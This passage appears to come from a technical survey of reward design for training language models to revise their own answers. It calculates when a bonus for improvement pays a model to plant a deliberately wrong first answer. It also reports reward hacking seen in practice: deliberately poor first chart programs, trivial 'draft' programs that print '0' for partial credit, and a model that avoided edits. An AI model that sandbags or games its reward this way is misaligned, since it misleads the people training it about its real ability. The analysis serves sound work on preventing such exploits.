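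In one of the breaks, a question asked how far a traveller had gone, and the model correctly answered 3,224 miles, the distance from Los Angeles to New York. It then fetched a graphic showing "254,000 miles", the length of the American rail network in 1916, and switched to the option with that number. The model had read the graphic accurately but mistook the figure for the traveller's distance. A larger penalty would discourage such switches only by discouraging switches in general.

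The transition utility itself made little difference to accuracy. When Lin and colleagues added it to a configuration that already protected the first answer in several ways, final accuracy on Video-MME stayed at 62.3% and first-answer accuracy fell from 62.3% to 62.0%.

### Charging for reflection that changes nothing

Penalties for breaking a correct answer don't discourage a model from reconsidering every answer at length and then keeping it. *SRPO* (2025) addresses this by rewarding reflection that is concise as well as effective. *M3-AD* uses a cruder method, a penalty of 0.5. If no reflection breaks a correct answer, the average reflection reward is positive only when more than a third of reflections fix a wrong one. If the point for a correct verdict is also counted, the threshold falls to one in five.

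*M3-AD* compares four sets of payments, all with 1 for a fix:

| Version | Break | No change in correctness |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | +0.5 |
| B | −1 | +0.5 |
| C | −1 | 0 |
| D | −1 | −0.5 |

Version C is the symmetric improvement bonus with α = 1, so comparing C with D isolates the effect of penalizing useless reflection. The paper reports that A, B and C led to redundant or ineffective reflections and that D gave the best results. The result for A and B is hardly surprising, since both reward reflection that achieves nothing.

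Other results in the paper make the benefit less certain. It tests the reflection reward with every combination of two other rewards, one for accuracy and one for consistent output. Adding the reflection reward raised detection accuracy by 0.3 points with neither of the others and by 4.2 points with both, but lowered it by 3.4 points with only the accuracy reward and by 2.3 points with only the consistency reward. Using all three rewards gave 80.3% accuracy, the best of the eight combinations. The rewards may work well only together, as the paper concludes, but differences between training runs could produce much the same pattern, and repeated runs would be needed to tell which explanation is right.

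### Equal or unequal penalties

Abbasloo and Cheng argue that the penalties for giving up a right answer and for keeping a wrong one should be equal. A reward for the final answer alone, they say, is the same for a model that keeps its right answer as for one that discards it and later recovers it, so some penalty for giving up a right answer is useful. But "penalizing capitulation alone would buy stability at the cost of revisability", since a model can avoid that penalty by never changing its answer. With both penalties at 0.5, each mistake lowers the reward by 1.5 in total, including the point lost for a wrong final answer.

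With equal penalties, the trained model still did not handle right and wrong challenges equally well. The models were tested on 327 questions against 17 challengers. Before training, Qwen3-8B ended on the right answer 53.3% of the time when its first answer was right and the challenge wrong, and 84.1% of the time when the challenge was right and its first answer wrong. After training, the first figure rose to 88.9% and the second fell to 53.3%. The model had gone from yielding too readily to holding too firmly, but its overall accuracy rose because cases where it should keep its answer were about three times as common as cases where it should change it.

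They also trained two models with the penalty for stubbornness raised from 0.5 to 2. Given the same first answers and challenges as the standard version, these models held right answers 5.3 points less often and accepted right challenges 6.5 points more often, so the average of the two rates barely changed. The higher penalty made one mistake less common and the other more common, without making the models better at judging which challenges were right. Similarly, in CoFiRe's sweep, a heavier break penalty made the model more timid but did not improve its first answers.

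Equal penalties are easier to justify when there is a challenge. If the challenge contains the right answer and the model rejects it, the model has made a bad choice with the right answer available. In intrinsic self-correction, a model that stays wrong may be unable to solve the problem, and a penalty for stubbornness would punish that inability too. Reflect-R1 resembles Self-Disagreement here, because its second answer can supply the correction. Chen and colleagues call their penalty a guard against overturning right answers, but it applies equally when the model ignores a right second answer. They report that revision raised accuracy by 1.41 points on Video-MME and 2.82 on LongVideoBench, though those gains come from the complete system, including the search for new frames.

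A comparison of rewards by Abbasloo and Cheng gives little reason to think that they must be exactly symmetric. After challenging its own answers, the model trained with the standard version got 236 of the 327 questions right, and the model trained with another version got 235. That other version had no penalty for rejecting a right challenge. It penalized abandoning a right answer by 0.5 and adopting a wrong challenge by 0.5, added 0.3 for a correction the model found itself, and halved the reward for a right first answer. Each version had only one training run, and the several differences between them could have cancelled out, but unequal rewards clearly did not ruin the result.

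The explicit ruling seems to have mattered more than the penalties. With no ruling or penalties, and rewards only for correct first and final answers, the model got 223 right. Adding both penalties, along with a formatting penalty and a double reward for unaided fixes, lowered this to 196, still without a ruling. In separate tests with three training runs per version, a model that had to give a ruling but got no reward for it reached 70.5%, compared with 73.5% when a correct ruling added 0.4 to the reward.

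For intrinsic self-correction, it is reasonable to start with a break penalty equal to the reward for a fix. A designer can then measure the fix and break rates on questions like those the model will face in use. If the model still makes changes that lower accuracy on those questions, a slightly larger penalty is worth trying, provided that fixes don't disappear along with the breaks.

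## Rewarding partial progress instead of right and wrong

The bonuses and penalties described so far mostly treat an answer as either right or wrong, so a revision that removes three of a program's four bugs gets no more reward than one that removes none. Many tasks allow finer scores, since a program can pass some of its tests and a written answer can contain some of the right words. If r1 and r2 can take any value from 0 to 1, the improvement bonus α(r2 − r1) also rewards partial repairs.

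Graded scores provide more training signal on hard problems, where the model seldom gets everything right. They also make the bonus grow as the first answer gets worse, which can encourage the model to start badly unless something other than the model in training supplies that answer.

### Scoring programs by the tests they pass

CoCoS, the method that Cho and colleagues developed for small programming models, scores each program by the share of its unit tests that it passes. If the first program scores r1 and the second scores r2, the reward for the pair is r2 − r1 plus half of r1. The added half gives the first program some weight of its own. The model in training writes both programs, so it controls the baseline, r1.

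Suppose a problem has five tests, and the first program passes two and the revised program passes four. The scores are 0.4 and 0.8, so an improvement bonus with α = 1 is 0.4, and the CoCoS reward is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. Under all-or-nothing scoring, both programs are wrong, so the bonus and the CoCoS reward are both 0. The table gives the improvement bonus for this and some other cases.

| Tests passed, first → revised | All-or-nothing bonus | Graded bonus |
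|---|---|---|
| 2 → 4 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 → 4 | 0 | 0.8 |
| 0 → 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 → 5 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 → 4 | −1 | −0.2 |

Partial scores help most when no attempt is fully right. Suppose four attempts at a problem end with 1, 2, 2 and 4 of its 5 tests passed. Under all-or-nothing scoring, the reward r2 is 0 for all four, so the model learns nothing from the problem. If r2 is instead the fraction of tests passed, RLOO gives the best attempt an advantage of about 0.47 and the worst about −0.33.

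In the last two rows, the model gains only 0.2 for passing the final test and loses only 0.2 for breaking a program that passed everything, although a program that fails one test in five is still wrong. A designer who gives partial credit may therefore want to add a separate reward for passing every test.

Graded scores also change the incentive to start badly. Under all-or-nothing scoring, a model that already submits a wrong first program gains nothing by making it worse. With graded scores, each additional test that the first program fails and the revision passes adds 0.2 to the bonus. If training applies that bonus to the first program's tokens, a slightly worse first program can earn slightly more, so training can lower the quality of first answers in small steps.

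Cho and colleagues compared the two kinds of scoring by training Qwen2.5-1.5B, an open model with 1.5 billion parameters, once with each. The training problems came from MBPP, a set of short Python tasks. They also evaluated the models on HumanEval and on ODEX, whose tasks use many software libraries. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns cover individual tests that went from failing to passing or the reverse.

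| Benchmark | Scoring in training | First answer right | Revised answer right | Tests gained | Tests lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBPP | all-or-nothing | 45.0 | 51.2 | 10.5 | 3.4 |
| MBPP | graded | 45.0 | 54.2 | 11.9 | 1.9 |
| HumanEval | all-or-nothing | 24.4 | 27.4 | 9.6 | 5.0 |
| HumanEval | graded | 29.3 | 32.3 | 4.7 | 3.1 |
| ODEX | all-or-nothing | 23.0 | 25.7 | 9.8 | 3.9 |
| ODEX | graded | 23.0 | 28.9 | 34.2 | 0.0 |

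The model trained on graded scores produced more correct revised answers on all three benchmarks than the model trained on right-or-wrong scores, and fewer of its passing tests failed after revision. On MBPP and ODEX, both models had the same first-answer accuracy, so the whole lead came from better revision. On HumanEval, revision added 3.0 points for both models, so the lead of 4.9 points, or eight problems, came from better first answers.

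The loss of tests on ODEX is smaller than the paper's text suggests. For all-or-nothing scoring, the text gives a loss of around 40% of previously passed tests, but the table gives 3.9. The 34.2% gain in tests passed also calls for some caution, because the share of problems solved rose by only 5.9 points.

### Whether passing more tests means getting closer

A program's pass rate can be a poor guide to how much work remains. In one example from Cho and colleagues, the model wrote a correct function for detecting duplicates in a list but gave it the wrong name, so the tests couldn't find it and all failed. The revision changed little more than the name and passed every test, which raised the graded score from 0 to 1.

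In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested graded scoring on models that write a single program without revising it. They trained three open models with GRPO, and one of them with RLOO as well, changing only the reward. Graded scoring changed average accuracy by +0.3, −0.2, −2.2 and −0.1 points in the four comparisons. When the models had 16 attempts at each problem, the share of problems solved at least once was 1.7 to 2.3 points lower with graded scoring.

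The graded rewards were more varied. In the run that Li and colleagues examined, 77.5% of the groups that gave any learning signal contained at least three different scores. But some programs scored well through brute force or by fitting the supplied tests, and some that needed only a small fix scored badly. When no program in a group passed every test, the updates from the partly successful ones often pointed in different directions and largely cancelled out.

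In Li and colleagues' main GRPO run, graded scoring did speed up early training. This may help explain the better results of CoCoS, whose starting model solved only 9% of the MBPP problems and would seldom have earned an all-or-nothing reward. But the early advantage was smaller with RLOO, which CoCoS uses, so this explanation is uncertain. Li and colleagues also tried switching from graded to all-or-nothing scoring a third of the way through training, but accuracy ended at 40.6%, the same as with all-or-nothing scoring throughout.

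A second problem is that easy tests usually outnumber hard ones. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Beyond Binary* with Qwen3-8B on TACO, a collection of programming problems. For 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that the model's programs passed each of them over 80% of the time. A program can then beat the group average by passing a few more easy tests, without progress on the hard ones that determine whether it is correct.

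VeRPO, the method from Wang and colleagues, gives more weight to tests that few of the current attempts pass and less to tests that belong to a large cluster of similar difficulty. It adds a separate reward for passing every test. Wang and colleagues report accuracy gains of up to 8.83 points over their baselines. Li and colleagues had less success with weighting by difficulty, which gave 40.4% accuracy against 40.6% for all-or-nothing scoring. However, their weights came from a range of other models and did not follow the progress of the model being trained.

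VeRPO also works when the model revises its program after seeing test results, and it avoids rewarding a bad start. It credits each program for its own test results, without subtracting the previous program's score. The reward for a complete solution shrinks with every further attempt. Intermediate scores can therefore make the feedback more detailed without an improvement bonus.

A model can also exploit partial credit that takes almost no work to earn. In an experiment in *Agnostics* (2025), a program earned 0.2 if it ran without an error but gave the wrong output, and 1 if it passed all its tests. The model often announced a "draft" and wrote a program that ignored the problem, for example by printing only "0". Reward from partial credit rose faster during training than reward from full credit, and the resulting models did worse than the comparison model on both sets of test problems.

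### Who writes the draft

In DeepRefine, the model in training has no control over the draft. Huang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *DeepRefine*, train a model to repair knowledge bases, which are stores of linked facts that another model consults to answer questions. The trained model looks up facts related to a question, diagnoses what is missing, wrong or redundant, and edits the store. A separate, frozen model answers the question once from the original store and once from the edited one. The reward, called "gain beyond draft", is

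F1(answer after editing) − F1(answer before editing)

F1 measures how much the words of an answer overlap with those of the reference answer. It combines the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference with the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer. If the reference is "Marie Curie" and the draft says "Pierre Curie", both shares are one half and F1 is 0.5. An edit that leads to the right name then earns 0.5.

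A poor draft leaves more to gain here too, but the trained model cannot make the draft worse. Subtracting the draft score also has little effect on training. DeepRefine uses GRPO, which subtracts the group's average reward and so cancels any draft score shared by all attempts at a question. The updates are then the same as if the reward were the final F1 alone.

Leaving the store unchanged is still a safe choice. Early in training, the model classified more questions as answerable without edits, which avoided the negative rewards for bad edits. Huang and colleagues describe this as a form of reward hacking. The model later produced longer reasoning and earned higher rewards.

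Reinforcement learning contributed a modest part of the final result. With the basic knowledge base and two ways of looking up facts, F1 averaged 31.9 across five question sets before any editing. Editing by the untrained eight-billion-parameter model raised it to 35.5, and training that model raised it to 36.7.

*MM-ReCoder* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by contrast, trains a model that writes its own draft. The model is given a picture of a chart and must write a Python program that reproduces it. Software runs the program and returns the resulting picture or an error message, and the model then revises its code. This is easier than intrinsic self-correction because the model can see what its first program produced.

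Each program receives a graded score, r1 or r2, based on features such as the chart's type, layout, text and colours. One version of the total reward is

r2 + γr1 + η × [1 if r2 > r1, otherwise 0]

Here γ is the weight of the first program's score. The bonus η is a flat amount, so a tiny improvement earns as much as a large one. Tang and colleagues trained versions with different weights and applied the total reward to both programs. Scores in the table are out of 100.

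| γ | η | First score | Revised score | First programs that ran | Revisions that repeated the first program |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 81.8 | 83.9 | 91.8% | 46.9% |
| 0 | 0.1 | 66.7 | 84.3 | 64.5% | 0.3% |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 85.0 | 85.5 | 96.5% | 55.6% |

Adding the bonus lowered the first score by 15.1 points and raised the revised score by only 0.4. Programs that ran were also affected. Among charts that rendered both times, revision added an average of 10.1 points with the bonus, compared with 0.2 without it. Tang and colleagues conclude that the model was exploiting the reward by deliberately writing extremely poor first programs.

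A flat bonus rewards any improvement in full, but it can still encourage a very bad first chart rather than a slightly flawed one, because a very bad draft makes the bonus more certain. The model can't be sure that its revision will beat a good first chart, while almost any competent revision will beat a terrible one. With γ at 0, the bad draft itself carries no penalty.

With γ at 0.5, lowering the first chart's score by more than 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1 reduces the reward by more than the bonus of 0.1 can add back. Smaller flaws could still increase the reward, but this run ended with good first charts and little useful revision. An incentive to start badly does not guarantee that the model will learn to do so. The final recipe drops both extra terms and begins by training only the revisions of a shared first program. Its revised score in the same comparison was 86.0.

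### Progress within one chain of reasoning

Partial progress is harder to score when a model has not yet given an answer. One approach is to estimate the chance of eventually reaching the right answer before and after each step, and reward the difference. In *Rewarding Progress*, Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) do this for mathematics problems, treating each line of a solution as a step. They estimate the chance of success with a second model, the *prover*, which tries to complete the unfinished solution.

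If Q_μ(h) is the prover's chance of success after step h, the progress made by that step is

A_μ(h) = Q_μ(h) − Q_μ(h − 1)

To estimate these chances, Setlur and colleagues sample complete solutions, cut them off after different steps, and have the prover finish each fragment several times. The share of right answers is the estimate. They then train a *process advantage verifier* to predict progress from the text, so that the prover doesn't have to finish every solution written during reinforcement learning. The effective reward for a step is

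Q_π(h) + α × A_μ(h)

where Q_π(h) is the chance that the model in training will itself succeed after the step.

The prover has to differ from the model in training, because the advantage already reflects that model's own progress. A very strong prover isn't much use either, because it can succeed from almost any starting point. When Setlur and colleagues rewarded the absolute chance of success under strong provers, the trained model learned only to rephrase the question, since the prover could still solve the problem afterwards.

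Their favoured provers for searching through possible solutions make several attempts and keep the best. If each attempt succeeds with probability Q, the chance that at least one of K attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − Q)^K. Suppose an attempt succeeds 10% of the time after one step and 30% of the time after another. With four attempts, the chances rise to 34% and 76%, which widens the gap between the steps from 20 to 42 percentage points. With 32 attempts, they are 97% and nearly 100%, a gap of only about 3 points. In the experiments, four attempts worked better than two or 32.

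Setlur and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Gemma models with two and nine billion parameters. Progress rewards gave more than 7% higher accuracy than rewards for the final answer alone, and the smaller model reached the accuracy of outcome-only training about six times faster. The best prover for both was the original two-billion-parameter model, even though the models in training soon became better than it. The method requires extra work beforehand because the prover has to complete many partial solutions to train the verifier.

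The model in training writes the earlier steps, so it controls where each measurement begins. But a step that lowers the prover's chance of success gets a negative reward. Suppose that chance is 40% at the start, 10% after a planted error and 70% after the repair. The two steps earn −0.3 and +0.6, for a total of 0.3, the same as going straight from 40% to 70%. This is the idea behind potential-based shaping, an older technique that the method draws on. The improvement bonus for two answers has no such penalty, because it starts counting only after the first answer.

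Meta reinforcement fine-tuning, or MRT, applies a similar reward to longer stretches of reasoning. Qu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Test-Time Compute via Meta Reinforcement Fine-Tuning*, divide a model's working into *episodes*, which end where words such as "Wait" or "Alternatively" mark a change of direction. The progress of episode z, given the earlier working c, is

J(μ given c and z) − J(μ given c)

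where J is the chance of a right answer and μ is normally the same model, forced to stop thinking and give its best guess. MRT adds this progress, multiplied by a weight α, to the ordinary reward for a right final answer. An episode does not have to contain a better answer than the one before. Ruling out a mistaken approach also counts if it makes the next guess more likely to be right.

In the reinforcement learning version, the software stops the model after a random number of episodes, then samples some continuations that answer immediately and others that go on thinking. If a quarter of the immediate answers and three quarters of the longer attempts are right, the extra thinking has made progress of 0.5. All the samples share the earlier working, so a poor beginning gives none of them an advantage. In the general formula, Qu and colleagues likewise take the earlier working from the previous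 version of the model.

They tested MRT on two models with 1.5 billion parameters that had already learned to reason at length. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks.

| Starting model | Before training | GRPO on final answers | MRT |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview | 54.5% | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 44.9% | 46.0% | 47.1% |

MRT improved accuracy two to three times as much as GRPO did, though its lead was only about one point in each case. It also matched GRPO's accuracy with 1.2 to 1.6 times fewer tokens. A plain penalty for long answers lowered the first model's accuracy to 50.8%. MRT needs more computation during training, and Qu and colleagues leave a comparison at equal total computation to later work.

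Later methods skip the extra attempts and measure the probability that a model assigns to the known right answer. *A²TGPO* (2026) describes one such reward for models that search for information over several turns. The reward is based on how much this probability changes after each turn, as measured by the model being trained. These probabilities also shift as the model learns. *CIGPO* (2026) uses a frozen reference model instead, so the same evidence always earns the same reward, though the model being trained still chooses which evidence to read.

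*CIGPO* rewards the change in the logarithm of the probability, which greatly increases the reward for improving from a low starting probability. Raising the probability from 10% to 50% earns 1.6, while raising it from 1% to 50% earns 3.9. If the reward were the change in the probability itself, these figures would be 0.40 and 0.49. An earlier turn that lowered the probability from 10% to 1% would lose 2.3, which cancels the extra reward as long as that turn receives its own score.

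## Calculating when a weak first answer earns more

If a trainer runs RLOO or GRPO on the whole two-answer text, one total reward trains the tokens of both answers. Under this *whole-trajectory credit*, the reward for a fix also reinforces the wrong first answer that made the fix possible. Whether a right or wrong first answer earns more on average depends on the fix rate, the break rate and the size of the bonus. With an improvement bonus of α = 10, a wrong first answer earns more once the two rates add up to about 18%. If the model can easily repair an error, making that error earns more reward than answering correctly at any α above 1.

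### What a right first answer is worth

The simplest case is a reward for the revised answer alone, r2. A right first answer earns 1 unless the model breaks it, which averages 1 − δ. A wrong first answer earns 1 only if the model fixes it, which averages ρ. Being right at first is therefore worth

1 − ρ − δ

In the invented test of 100 questions, the model fixes 15% of its wrong first answers and breaks 3.3% of its right ones, so a right first answer earns 0.967 on average and a wrong one 0.15, a difference of about 0.82.

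Lin and colleagues derive this result, their Observation 1, from the formula for revised accuracy, ρ + (1 − ρ − δ)a. If ρ and δ stay fixed, each extra point of first-answer accuracy adds only 1 − ρ − δ points to the expected reward, so a model that fixes more of its errors gains less from avoiding them. For a model that always copies its first answer, both rates are zero, and a right first answer adds 1 to the expected reward. If a model instead ignores its first answer and solves the problem afresh, its revised answer on any one question is equally likely to be right whether the first was right or wrong. Then ρ + δ = 1, and the first answer doesn't affect the expected reward.

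If the reward is only the improvement, r2 − r1, a right first answer can never earn a positive reward. On average it earns −δ and a wrong one earns ρ, so starting with a right answer lowers the expected reward by ρ + δ. Lin and colleagues point out that choosing between trained models by Δ has the same bias towards weak first answers.

The same subtraction works for other rewards. The last column below shows how much more a right first answer earns on average than a wrong one.

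| Total reward | Right, then kept | Wrong, then fixed | Value of being right at first |
|---|---|---|---|
| r2 | 1 | 1 | 1 − (ρ + δ) |
| r1 + r2 | 2 | 1 | 2 − (ρ + δ) |
| r2 − r1 | 0 | 1 | −(ρ + δ) |
| r2, plus c for a fix | 1 | 1 + c | 1 − δ − (1 + c)ρ |
| r2 − r1/2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 − (ρ + δ) |

Lin and colleagues used the fourth reward for their comparison model, which fixed 26.6% of its errors on the questions where it fetched more video frames. At that rate, the bonus c would have to reach about 2.8 before a wrong first answer earned more than a right one, or somewhat less if the model also changed right answers to wrong ones. A smaller bonus weakens the incentive to answer well at first but doesn't reverse it.

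The last reward is the one Cho and colleagues use in CoCoS. They also train on a single reward for the whole trajectory, so the calculation applies directly. If programs scored only 0 or 1, a wrong first program would earn more once ρ + δ passed 50%. CoCoS uses graded scores, so whether a weaker first program earns more depends on how much of the lost score the revision recovers. If the first program scores 0.2 lower, the total reward rises as long as the revised program scores less than 0.1 lower as a result.

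### How large a bonus reverses the incentive

Now take the full reward, r1 + r2 + α(r2 − r1). It pays 2 for staying right, 1 + α for a fix, 1 − α for a break and 0 for staying wrong. The averages are

right first answer: 2 − (1 + α)δ

wrong first answer: (1 + α)ρ

difference: 2 − (1 + α)(ρ + δ)

A high break rate makes a wrong first answer more attractive because the model can incur the break penalty only after a right first answer. A model that often changes right answers to wrong ones can avoid the penalty by starting with a wrong answer.

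A wrong first answer earns more when ρ + δ exceeds 2/(1 + α).

| α | A wrong first answer earns more once ρ + δ passes |
|---|---|
| 1 | 100% |
| 3 | 50% |
| 5 | 33% |
| 10 | 18% |
| 20 | 10% |

Kumar and colleagues used α = 10, so their published results give realistic rates to put into the formula. The "before" and "after" rows describe the Gemini models before and after SCoRe training.

| Test | ρ | δ | ρ + δ | Value of being right at first, α = 10 | α at which the sign changes |
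|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, before | 9.7% | 30.0% | 39.7% | −2.4 | 4.0 |
| MATH, after | 14.5% | 2.3% | 16.8% | +0.15 | 10.9 |
| HumanEval, before | 17.1% | 9.1% | 26.2% | −0.9 | 6.6 |
| HumanEval, after | 32.1% | 5.8% | 37.9% | −2.2 | 4.3 |

These values are calculated for a hypothetical trainer who combines SCoRe's bonus with whole-trajectory credit. Kumar and colleagues used turn-wise credit, so the values don't describe SCoRe's actual training. The rates are also only approximate for training, because they tested the models by always taking the most likely next token but trained them on random samples.

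The hypothetical trainer would see the incentive to start wrong change differently in the two subjects. In mathematics, it is strong before training because the model breaks 30% of its right answers. If the model learns to leave right answers alone, as SCoRe's did, the incentive disappears on average, but only by a small margin. Before that happens, the model could also raise its reward by giving fewer right first answers. In programming, the incentive gets stronger as the model improves. SCoRe almost doubled the share of wrong answers that the model fixed, and a model that fixes more of them loses less by starting wrong.

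### Why average rates can mislead

A bonus may be unsafe even when the sum is below the threshold, as the 16.8% on MATH is. RLOO and GRPO compare attempts at the same question, so the rates that matter are those on questions where the first answer is sometimes right and sometimes wrong. Questions that the model always gets right or always gets wrong lower the average.

Suppose a model always gets 52 out of 100 questions right on both attempts and another 32 wrong on both. On the remaining 16, each of its answers has an independent 50% chance of being right. On average, the model gets 8 of those 16 right at first, then changes 4 of them to wrong answers and corrects 4 of the 8 it got wrong.

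Over all 100 questions, the fix rate is 4 out of 40, or 10%, and the break rate is 4 out of 60, or 6.7%. Their sum is 16.7%, so with α = 10 the formula gives a right first answer 0.17 more reward on average than a wrong one. But on the 84 predictable questions, every attempt earns the same reward and every advantage is zero. All the training signal comes from the other 16, where both rates are 50% and a right first answer earns 9 less on average than a wrong one.

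A designer can check for this by sampling each training question several times and calculating the two rates only on questions that get both right and wrong first answers. The result will usually be higher than the overall figure, though rarely as extreme as in this example.

### Planted errors

The formula also treats every wrong first answer as equally hard to fix. A fix rate of 14.5% describes errors the model made while trying to solve the problem, and many of those problems were probably too hard for it. A *planted error* is a mistake the model could have avoided and then repairs. If the model can work out that the answer is 3, it can write 1 first and then 3, and the repair will almost always succeed.

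When the model can answer a question reliably, it earns 2 by answering correctly and keeping the answer, and 1 + α by planting an error and repairing it. Planting the error therefore earns more whenever α is above 1, however low the ordinary fix rate is. Kumar and colleagues recommend an α "ideally larger than 1.0", which is the range where planting an error earns more under whole-trajectory credit.

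If the model never changes a right answer to a wrong one, planting an error earns more on average than starting with a right answer when the chance of repair exceeds 2/(1 + α), which is 67% for α = 2 and 18% for α = 10. A planted error that the model is sure to repair earns the same as a right first answer if the only reward is r2, and 1 less if the reward is r1 + r2.

Planting a wrong first answer can also earn more reward when the model is unsure. Suppose its best answer has probability p of being right. Giving that answer twice earns 2p on average, while giving a deliberately wrong answer and then the best one earns (1 + α)p. The ratio of these rewards is the same for every p, so a model could use one strategy for all questions without judging which it can solve.

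On MATH, the model trained with SCoRe got 60.0% of its first answers and 64.4% of its revised answers right, so its average reward at α = 10 is 0.600 + 0.644 + 10 × 0.044, or about 1.68. If the same model always wrote a wrong answer first and then gave its usual first answer as the revision, its average reward would be 0.60 × 11 = 6.6, almost four times as much. Its revised accuracy would fall to 60%, and its first-answer accuracy to zero. At α = 1, the same switch would lower the average reward from 1.29 to 1.20.

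Abbasloo and Cheng report seeing this exploit in their own codebase. A model can learn the strategy gradually. Careless slips are easier to fix than misunderstandings, so the model fixes them more often and they receive more reinforcement. As slips become more common, the fix rate rises, which makes wrong first answers even more valuable.

### One group of four samples

The effect is visible in a single GRPO update. Suppose the model attempts one question four times, giving a first and a second answer each time. Two attempts get both answers right, one corrects a wrong first answer, and one gets both wrong. With α = 10, the total rewards are 2, 2, 11 and 0, respectively. The average is 3.75 and the standard deviation is about 4.26.

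| First → revised | Reward, α = 10 | Advantage | Reward, no bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right → right | 2 | −0.41 | 2 | +0.90 |
| right → right | 2 | −0.41 | 2 | +0.90 |
| wrong → right | 11 | +1.70 | 1 | −0.30 |
| wrong → wrong | 0 | −0.88 | 0 | −1.51 |

With the bonus, both attempts that were right throughout have negative advantages. Because the advantage applies to every token, the update makes the model less likely to give their right first answers and less likely to keep them. It reinforces only the attempt that began with an error. RLOO would change the sizes of the advantages but not their signs.

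In this group, the right attempts have negative advantages for any α above 3. The threshold would have been 1, as it is for planted errors, if the model had fixed both wrong first answers instead of only one.

A break can also distort the update. If the four rewards are 2, 2, −9 and 0, where −9 is the reward for a break, the average is −1.25. The attempt that was wrong both times now has a positive advantage of 0.27, and the attempt that started right and then broke has an advantage of −1.70. Because that advantage applies to the whole trajectory, the update lowers the probability of the correct first answer along with that of the mistaken revision.

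### The bicycle that rode in circles

Reinforcement learning researchers met a similar problem long before language models. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a software agent to balance a bicycle and ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for riding towards the goal but did not penalize it for riding away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point and collected the reward on the part of each circle that led towards the goal.

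Klassen (2016) gives a smaller version in the lecture *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. A bicycle moves along a row of positions towards a goal worth 100 points, and every move loses 1 point. To speed up learning, the designer adds 3 points for each move towards the goal. A move forward now earns 2 and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back earns 1. The bicycle can repeat this indefinitely and earn more than it would by finishing. Subtracting 3 points for each move away from the goal fixes this, because going forward and back then loses 2, as it did before the bonus.

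A two-answer model can't circle in this way, because it has only one chance to make a fix. The bonus can still do harm, because even a bonus given only once can change which behaviour earns the most reward, as *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes.

If the bonus is one-sided, a model that gives more than two answers can earn it repeatedly by alternating between wrong and right. Answering wrong, right, wrong, right earns 2c for the two fixes, and the change from right to wrong doesn't reduce the bonus. The symmetric bonus prevents this by subtracting α for that change, so the total is α − α + α = α. But the total always equals α times the difference between the last score and the first, so starting wrong still increases it.

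### The payment that the bonus leaves out

Klassen's remedy is an example of *potential-based shaping*, which comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The designer gives every state a number, its *potential* Φ, that estimates how promising the state is. Moving from state s to state s′ then earns an extra

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor. Ng and colleagues prove that adding these payments never changes which behaviour is best. They also prove that no other kind of extra payment for moving between states can guarantee this without further assumptions about the task.

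The reason is that the intermediate potentials cancel when γ = 1. Each is added when the agent arrives at a state and subtracted when it leaves, so only the last potential minus the first remains. The agent can't affect the first potential, but it may affect the last. *Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) gives an example with two possible endings, one with a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the other with a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Without discounting, the totals are 1,000 and 110, so the agent prefers the ending with no reward. Grześ shows that the guarantee holds for tasks that end if the designer sets the potential to zero wherever an attempt stops.

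In the two-answer setting, the natural potential is zero before the model has answered and α times the score of the current answer after that. The model should then receive αr1 for writing the first answer and α(r2 − r1) for revising it. The improvement bonus includes the reward for revising but omits the αr1 for the first answer.

| Outcome | Omitted payment, αr1 | Improvement bonus, α(r2 − r1) | Sum |
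|---|---|---|---|
| Stays right | α | 0 | α |
| Fix | 0 | α | α |
| Break | α | −α | 0 |
| Stays wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Restoring the missing reward term removes the exploit. The total reward becomes r1 + (1 + α)r2, which at α = 10 is 12 for two correct answers and 11 for a wrong answer followed by a correct one. Deliberately starting with a wrong answer now lowers the total reward by 1 for any α.

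Unfortunately, the incentive to revise also disappears. In the invented example from earlier, the copier is right 80% of the time on both answers, while the corrector improves from 60% on its first answer to 80% on its second.

| Total reward | Copier | Corrector |
|---|---|---|
| r1 + r2 | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| r1 + r2 + 10(r2 − r1) | 1.6 | 3.4 |
| r1 + 11r2, with the missing payment restored | 9.6 | 9.4 |

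The improvement bonus puts the corrector well ahead of the copier. Restoring the missing term gives the copier a lead of 0.2, the same as with no bonus. If the designer also follows Grześ and sets the final potential to zero, a last term of −αr2 cancels what is left of the bonus, and the reward is r1 + r2. Under whole-trajectory credit, every attempt then has the same advantage as it would with no added terms.

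Some designers keep the final potential on purpose. *Tev* (Hu, Pramanick and colleagues, 2026) trains agents on long computing tasks and scores the workspace after every turn against known correct intermediate states. The untouched workspace scores 0, and the rewards for progress add up to 0.25 times the final score. This changes the objective, as Hu and colleagues acknowledge, because unfinished work now earns some reward. But two attempts that reach the same final workspace earn the same reward, so an agent gains nothing by destroying finished work and rebuilding it. Every attempt at a task also starts from the same workspace, so the agent can't make its starting point worse.

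*Lifted State Policy Optimization* (2026) describes a self-correction reward that sums to the improvement from the starting draft to the final one, minus penalties for the amount of editing and the number of steps. This sum still grows when the starting draft gets worse. If the trained model wrote that draft and received credit for the whole sum, the editing penalty would discourage it from planting extensive errors, but the penalty for correcting a single wrong digit would be small.

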